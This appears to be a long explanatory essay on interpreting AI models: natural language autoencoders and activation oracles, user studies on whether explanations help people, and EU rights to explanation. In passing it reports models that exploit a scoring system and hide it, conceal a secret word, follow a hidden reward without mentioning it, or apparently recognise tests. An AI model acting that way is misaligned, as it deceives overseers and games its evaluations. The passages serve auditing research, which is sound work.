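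To test whether this mattered, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". The reconstructor turned the original and the edited text into two activations, and the researchers took the difference between them, Δ. They then replaced Claude's activation at the line break with

h + α × |h| × Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength of the change. With a large enough α, Claude stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". The intervention succeeded about half the time. Some of the failures were nearly right but odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

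The description had therefore identified something that influenced the rhyme. However, the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made Claude more likely to write about mice even if it had not altered a plan.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The prompt asked Claude for an odd number, but a line of code in its instructions rewarded even ones, and Claude almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited the description of Claude's activation at the end of that line, changing the reward to a penalty. Adding the resulting difference to the activation made odd answers more common than adding a random change did. The edit did not tell Claude to give an odd number, so it seems to have altered something that came before the choice. However, small changes to the prompt altered Claude's behaviour, and the researchers could not reliably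 reproduce the set-up through the company's public service.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the state influenced the choice, but they think it is still unclear what the state was. It could have been a belief about the reward, a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards a certain kind of number, since each would have responded to the intervention in the same way.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

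Their main objection is that a description can score well even if part of it is false. Suppose a description includes the claims that a state is active on words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right activation, in which case deleting the second would not affect the score. Replacing the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the score only if the new words moved the reconstruction further from the target. Šekrst and Geld compare the description to a witness statement that lets the police pick out a suspect but doesn't establish what the suspect did.

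Claims about a state's role can affect the score, as the edit from "reward" to "penalty" shows. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge this but argue that the score depends on where such words move the reconstruction, whether or not the claims are true.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general version. Imagine a verbalizer that swaps the words "rewarded" and "penalized" in every description, and a reconstructor that swaps them back before it does anything else. If z is a description, s the swap and R the original reconstructor, then

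R(s(s(z))) = R(z)

The descriptions can be changed so that a reader would believe the opposite of what they originally meant, while every reconstruction score stays the same. Even the highest score therefore can't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

Such a neat swap is unlikely after a warm start on ordinary English. The proof means that researchers have to check descriptions in some other way, not that real descriptions are misleading. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges each claim separately by whether it is true of the activation and grounded in it. Even this stricter test doesn't check whether the claim describes what the model goes on to compute, which is what people want to know when they ask how it reached a decision.

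### Starting from false descriptions

A replication from summer 2026, which Denamganaï cites, shows how far the score can diverge from the truth. The researchers trained natural language autoencoders on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with about 7 billion weights. For one autoencoder, they changed the warm start by having Claude write false descriptions of each passage. Claude then judged the verbalizers' claims about 1,000 new passages. The replication calls a claim "plausible" if it is true of the passage, whether or not it is convincing.

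| | Ordinary warm start | False warm start |
|---|---|---|
| Score after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Final score | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder that started from falsehoods almost reached the ordinary one's score, but more than 99% of its claims remained implausible. Even the ordinary autoencoder's share of plausible claims fell by nearly two-thirds during the later training, while its score rose.

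The false descriptions still contained some information. Claude usually quoted the end of the passage correctly, even when it invented the rest. An autoencoder warm-started on only the final paragraph of each description, which concerns the last token, still reached 0.67. The false claims may also have varied with the passage in ways the reconstructor could learn to use.

Training did remove material that was merely useless. When the researchers added a sentence to every description saying that Carthage must be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. The verbalizer has limited space, and a sentence that never changes doesn't help tell one activation from another. False statements that vary with the passage can help, so training puts less pressure on the verbalizer to drop them.

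The replication used a small, old model and a fifth of the usual documents. Anthropic's autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes true claims much more often, although its score is only 0.61. The text supports about 64% of its claims about a passage's theme, but only about a quarter of its claims about particular names and details are right.

Longer training doesn't necessarily make the descriptions more useful. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several versions on another Qwen model and tested them on tasks with known answers. Every result improved during the first 100 rounds. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for working out how Qwen had solved a mathematics problem or when a piece of prose had been written.

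Researchers also tried rewarding true claims directly, with Claude as the judge. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague and hard to fault. Using the reward only for the last 50 rounds avoided this problem and made checkable claims substantially more accurate. But Claude could judge only claims about the passage and its likely continuation, so the reward did not improve claims about the model's reasoning.

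### A source of hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the descriptions contain invented details, and advise reading them for themes, especially those that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They also note that the verbalizer is a full language model and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Each autoencoder reads only one layer. It writes up to about 500 tokens for every activation, so covering every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens is impractical.

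The researchers therefore use the descriptions mainly to form hypotheses, which they test by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. In one case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka" appeared in the user's message, and Claude still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer left in the original language, and they later found such examples. The descriptions did not have to be reliable, because the training data supplied the evidence.

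Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an announcement for general readers, reports a more systematic test. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI agent then investigated the model without access to its training data. The agent discovered the hidden motive in less than 3% of attempts without a natural language autoencoder and in 12% to 15% with one. This is a large improvement, but most attempts still failed.

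Other tests also suggest that the descriptions can reveal information a model doesn't state. Bazzani and Mossing had Qwen guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age group or the period of a piece of prose. For almost every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text itself. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied models trained to conceal a secret word. They recovered the word in most cases by describing how each model's activations differed from the original model's.

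Šekrst and Geld object that independent checks are easiest to find where people need them least. The training data could confirm the guess about Russian, but nothing comparable can confirm that a model privately believes it is being tested. According to Anthropic, the descriptions indicated such awareness on 26% of problems in a popular coding test and in less than 1% of real conversations. Making test prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it about the same. Something inside the model seems to distinguish tests from ordinary use, but it might be responding to artificial wording or a familiar format, which would produce the same measurements.

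Šekrst and Geld suggest a partial remedy based on the rhyme experiment. Researchers would edit the claim about a state's role and see whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score doesn't support the claim. If it does, they can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activation and check whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This would restore the kind of test used in the Texas case, with much less work per claim.

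### Predicting what would change an answer

A description that explains a decision should help someone predict when the decision would have been different. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested this on unexpected behaviour that nobody had planted. In one case, the open model Gemma described a short program and gave the wrong range for its random numbers in 26 of 30 attempts. The program's two inputs had the misleading names "max" and "min". When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

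An AI agent saw the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a tool that reads activations. The researchers tried three kinds of tool: natural language autoencoders, translators that answer questions, and sparse autoencoders, which break an activation down into a small number of labelled patterns. None of them improved the agent's predictions. This held for two target models and three families of agent, even when the researchers tried hard to get better use out of the tools.

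The tools sometimes gave the agent useful hints, but they misled it about as often. Their outputs usually mentioned both the part of the prompt that the edit would alter and the behaviour in question, but hardly ever connected the two. Among edits that did change the behaviour, the autoencoder's descriptions stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This is close to what Šekrst and Geld would expect from text that identifies a state without explaining it.

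Most of these behaviours were simple, and the conversation alone was often enough to guess the cause. The tools might be more useful for elaborate deception, where the transcript reveals less. Even so, Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on such tools should count only as "suggestive evidence".

Denamganaï found a similar gap with hints, using Qwen2.5-7B and a Gemma model with 12 billion weights. In some prompts, a hint such as a professor's opinion changed the model's answer. In others, the same kind of hint pointed to the answer the model would have given anyway. The two kinds of prompt look alike, but given a random prompt of each kind, a simple formula fitted to the activations could identify which was which 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model and the questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet none of the 465 descriptions for Qwen or the 630 for Gemma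 mentioned a hint.

Denamganaï read the activations at only one point, just before the answer, so descriptions at other tokens might have included the hint. An omission at that point would still matter to the lender. If the branch manager's opinion had turned an approval into a refusal, the description might show that the model was about to decide on a loan but omit the reason.

### Translators that answer questions

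An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a version whose prompt contains one or more activations in placeholder positions, followed by a question in plain English. Developers train it on tasks with known answers, such as saying what was in a hidden instruction, answering a yes-or-no question about a passage, or predicting the words just before or after the point where the activation was recorded.

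Unlike reconstruction, this training penalizes false answers. Researchers can also ask a specific question instead of hoping that a general description will cover it. However, developers can train an oracle only on questions whose answers they know. Nobody has a large collection of correct answers to questions like "Why did the model refuse this loan?", so the oracle has to generalize from easier ones.

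The question may also suggest an answer. An oracle asked whether a model takes the user for a Russian speaker could answer yes because that sounds likely. A natural language autoencoder that mentions Russian without being asked about it gives somewhat stronger evidence. In the case of the Russian replies, nobody would have known to ask. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the results by about 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

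If an oracle doesn't mention a concept, that is not strong evidence that the concept is absent. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes blind spots, where an activation may contain a concept that the oracle cannot put into words. Users also cannot rely on an oracle to indicate when it is uncertain. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) finds that some oracles' own activations contain signs of uncertainty that their stated confidence does not reflect.

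Direct comparisons don't yet favour either kind of translator. Denamganaï tested how well each translator's text helped another language model pick the true account of a conversation from close but false alternatives. A score of 0% meant the text helped no more than an irrelevant one, and 100% meant it led to a perfect ranking. On Gemma, the autoencoder's descriptions scored about 25%, the oracle's answers 19% and the conversation itself nearly 100%. The oracle was at a disadvantage because it received only the request "Describe this text." and read a layer it hadn't been trained on. In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, agents could ask their oracle whatever they liked, but it still didn't help them predict which edits would change a model's behaviour.

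## Whether explanations help the people who receive them

In Karvonen and colleagues' experiment, descriptions of a model's activations did not help AI agents predict the model's behaviour. People often do no better with explanations either, but they tend to say that the explanations helped.

An explanation can benefit someone in four ways, and each needs its own test. It can make people feel informed, which researchers measure by asking for ratings. It can help them predict the model's output, which researchers test by having them guess it for new inputs. It can improve the decisions they make with the model's advice, in which case they should be right more often than people who get the same advice without an explanation. It can also help them contest a decision, and the natural measure is how many wrong decisions they get reversed.

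### Predicting what a model will do

In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested how well 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict the outputs of two neural networks. One network classified film reviews, and the other predicted from census records whether someone earned more than $50,000.

In the first test, students studied 16 inputs with the network's outputs, then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They studied the same 16 again with explanations and repeated their predictions. In the second test, they saw an input, the network's output and an edited version of the input. They predicted the network's output for the edited version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The network was wrong on about half the inputs, so students could not score well just by giving the correct answer.

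The researchers tried LIME, three other methods and a combination of all four. Anchor gives conditions under which the network nearly always produces the same output. The prototype method shows the known example most similar to the input, and the decision-boundary method edits the input step by step until the output changes. The table shows the change in students' accuracy, in percentage points. The first two columns pool both tests, and the last two pool both kinds of data.

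| Explanation | Film reviews | Census records | New inputs | Edited inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| All four combined | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the gains from LIME on census records and from prototypes on edited inputs were statistically significant. Even these two may be due to chance, because about one comparison in 20 would pass the test by luck if no explanation worked. The margins of error were around 10 points, so the experiment could also have missed some real benefits.

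In one of the failures, the network rated "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" as positive, and Anchor's explanation was the word "bittersweet". The edited version replaced that word with "teary", among other changes. The explanation meant that having "bittersweet" in the sentence was enough for a positive rating, but students needed to know how the network would rate the sentence without it.

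The students also rated from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". The combined version was among the highest rated, although it did not clearly improve their predictions. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better when they had rated an explanation highly. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews other prediction tests, and their results are similarly mixed. For example, highlighting parts of a picture did not help people predict how a system would answer questions about it.

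### Finding a fault that nobody has mentioned

Predicting a model's behaviour matters most when the model has a hidden fault. The patches of snow that LIME highlighted helped students find one in the husky classifier, but less obvious faults are harder to find. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some of the classifiers were sound, and others relied on a misleading cue that the researchers had planted in the training photographs. The researchers warned one group that such cues might exist but did not warn the other.

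The table gives the median recommendation, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The concept scores measure how strongly an output depends on a concept, such as stripes, that someone must define beforehand.

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
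| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations moved from recommending the faulty classifier to the middle of the scale. Only the concept scores led people to reject it, and only after a warning. The influential training examples lowered the rating of the sound classifier as much as that of the faulty one, so they may just have made people cautious. These medians are crude, though, because people who received a warning but no explanation rated the faulty classifier above the sound one.

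In separate tests without participants, Adebayo and colleagues found that attribution maps often highlighted a visible tag even when the classifier did not use it. The maps were also poor at revealing reliance on a blurred background. They advise using such maps to check a suspicion about a visible cue, on pictures that contain it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful and proposes a way to measure whether an explanation method can reveal unknown cues. Even if a method does well on that measure, a person may still have to notice what its explanations reveal.

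### Deciding with a model's advice

Many earlier studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Gagan Bansal, Tongshuang Wu and colleagues (2020) noted that the models in those studies were much more accurate than the people. In one study, people classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake with 51.1% accuracy alone and 74.6% when shown a model's predictions with explanations, while the model alone reached 87.0%. Anything that made people follow the model more often would have improved their accuracy.

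Bansal and colleagues therefore selected questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Across their studies, 1,626 people judged reviews of beer or books, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance exam. Some worked alone, while the others saw the AI's recommendation and confidence level, with or without an explanation.

On beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they reached 89% without explanations and 88% when LIME highlighted the words behind the AI's answer. On the other two tasks, people and the AI also did better together than either did alone, and explanations again did not improve their combined accuracy. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when that answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong.

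People over-rely on a model when they accept its wrong answers. To reduce this, Bansal and colleagues also tried explaining the second most likely answer whenever the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but this helps only if they can find a better answer, and their overall accuracy did not improve.

A Carnegie Mellon University study, *Assisting Human Decisions in Document Matching* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2023), found that explanations can make decisions worse. The study was meant to model the common task of matching papers submitted to scientific conferences with suitable reviewers. It used an easier task that did not require experts, in which 271 people matched a short summary to one of three news articles. A model scored each article's similarity to the summary. On the hard questions, all three articles covered the same subject, and picking the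 highest-scoring one would have been right only a third of the time.

| Highlights in the articles | Accuracy on hard questions |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| SHAP | 35.2% |
| Automatic summary | 36.7% |
| Sentences most similar to the summary | 58.6% |

SHAP highlighted the words that had affected the model's score. Since the score was a poor guide on hard questions, even a perfect account of it would have pointed people to the wrong details. In one example, three articles described a volcanic eruption in Chile, and only the correct one mentioned rising river levels, but SHAP barely highlighted that passage. The sentence highlights, which did not explain the model, worked much better because they helped people compare the texts.

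Most people in every group that saw highlights called them helpful, including those the highlights had misled. Chen and Talwalkar (2023), in *Are model explanations useful in practice?*, describe this as greater confidence combined with worse decisions, although participants were asked whether the highlights helped, not how confident they were in each answer. They also report that, in a study with professional fraud analysts and real transactions, LIME, SHAP and a third method did not improve decisions compared with showing the model's score alone.

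### Explanations from language models

Language models usually include reasons with their answers even when users don't ask for them, and the reasons are fluent whether or not the answer is correct. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictitious model called Theta. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct.

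| What came with Theta's answer | Theta right | Theta wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Both | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped in both cases, even though 189 of the 308 people never opened one. If people responded the same way to a more accurate model, explanations alone would lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the model was right more than about 75% of the time, but the people misled by an explanation would still be worse off.

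Explanations that contradicted themselves sometimes helped people reject Theta's wrong answers. One such explanation gave population figures that did not support its own conclusion about Brazil. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones. A developer who makes explanations read more smoothly may therefore remove the only sign of an error that a reader could have noticed.

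In a smaller interview study by the same team, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers, although the explanations were justifications, not reports of the computation.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested whether arguments for and against an answer work better than an argument for it alone. High school graduates judged answers to science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. The study's figures imply that people accepted about 53% of wrong answers when they saw only the answer, 58% when they also saw an argument for it, and 47% when they saw arguments for and against. Each of the five groups had only 25 people, so the difference between 53% and 47% is about six judgements.

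People who read the model's full reasoning were right in 60.4% of their judgements, the same as people who read the two-sided arguments, while people who saw just the answer were right in 53.8%. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But the full reasoning mostly helped people accept correct answers, while the two-sided arguments also helped them reject some wrong ones.

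Persuasiveness seems to be a poor goal for explanations. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that persuasive explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones, and did not improve average accuracy. It also cites a meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues, which found that older kinds of explanation, based on features or rules, often improved decisions no more than showing the prediction alone.

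### When explanations did help

The task makes a large difference to whether explanations help. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, asked 27 people to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. Accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when people saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation or a heatmap, their confidence rose but their accuracy slipped to 48.8%.

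They then tested 80 other people on LSAT questions, with an AI that was right 60% of the time. Here explanations from a language model worked very well:

| Support | People's accuracy | Agreed when AI was right | Correct when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
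| Answer and language model's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Each group had only 20 people, but an advantage this large is unlikely to be due to chance. The two tasks may have given such different results because readers can compare each step of a logical argument with the question on the page, which is much harder to do with a verbal account of a visual pattern. But even people given the best explanations left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

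Developers can also train explanations to improve decisions. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to judge whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Leading language models gave them hints about what to look for, but no verdict. Over 21,263 decisions, people were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The hints tended to list signs of human writing even when an AI had written the text.

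The researchers used these decisions to train a simulator that predicts what a person will decide after reading a text, x, and an explanation, e. They then trained a language model to write explanations with a high value of

log p(person gives the correct answer | x, e)

In a new experiment with real people, accuracy rose to 63.8%, at least 8 percentage points above the alternatives, one of which rewarded explanations that people preferred. The reward does not measure faithfulness, so a hint can score well even if the model did not use it to detect AI writing.

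None of these experiments asked people to contest a decision about themselves. A direct test would be to give explanations to refused applicants, some of them wrongly refused, and count how many wrong refusals the applicants got overturned and how many hopeless appeals they made. Lawmakers have already assumed that explanations help people contest decisions.

### What a refused person can demand

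The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, lets people contest decisions that software makes alone and that significantly affect them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase requires in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025).

A woman identified in the judgment as CK wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her insufficiently creditworthy. Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency claimed that its method was a trade secret, and told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court that later heard the case, the score the agency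 sent her indicated very good credit, so the explanation did not match the decision.

An Austrian court ruled for CK in 2019, but she could not get the ruling enforced. An expert advised the Vienna court that the agency should disclose her data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR required.

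The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and it must show them which of their data the system used. The system's complexity does not excuse a failure to provide one.

The Court also held that it is not enough to hand over a complex formula or algorithm, or to describe every step in detail. The right is meant to help people understand a decision so that they can contest it, and most people could not get that understanding from a formula.

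Instead, the Court suggested that it might be enough to tell someone to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, such as telling the applicant with the new job that a year in that job would have led to approval.

Trade secrets do not automatically override the right either. If a company says an explanation would reveal one, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out Austria's provision that normally denied access in such cases.

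### The right in the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover cases where an employee makes the final decision with a model's help. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* covers such cases for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, with one category excepted. These uses include assessing people's creditworthiness. If a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken".

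It is uncertain whether people can use this right yet. *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for organisations that use AI, gives the right's original start date as 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that this law postponed the obligations for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, but SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* notes that the Act's general start date did not change.

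Article 86 is in a chapter on monitoring and market surveillance, so it has arguably applied since August. A lender could reply that a right concerning high-risk systems makes little sense before the main rules for those systems apply. For now, an applicant refused by software alone has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

### Which "why" the law requires

In practice, the GDPR mainly requires an account of what the decision depended on. The Court asks for the "procedure and principles actually applied", but it rejects a step-by-step description of the computation and is willing to accept an account of which changes would have altered the result. The word "actually" means the account must also be faithful. A letter that gave the applicant's debt as the reason would fail if the decision hadn't depended on debt, however reasonable the letter sounded.

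Neither law, as described here, requires the lender to prove in its explanation that the refusal was right. "The main elements of the decision" in Article 86 could include an employee's own grounds, since the employee may have considered facts that the model never received. Listing those grounds wouldn't show that they were good.

Rerunning the model with changed inputs is the most direct way to supply what the Court describes. The lender should report several changes, as Wachter and colleagues recommend. SHAP scores are less suitable, because the applicant could not learn from equal scores for the job and the postcode that changing either one was enough. A language model's own account of its decision, or a sentence from a system trained on people's justifications, would need checking against the same reruns.

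Even a faithful explanation may not prove that the refusal was wrong, but the GDPR gives people a separate right to see their data, which can reveal a mistake in the record. Applicants have more difficulty checking the explanation itself, as CK found, but a court or authority with access to the model could check it for them.
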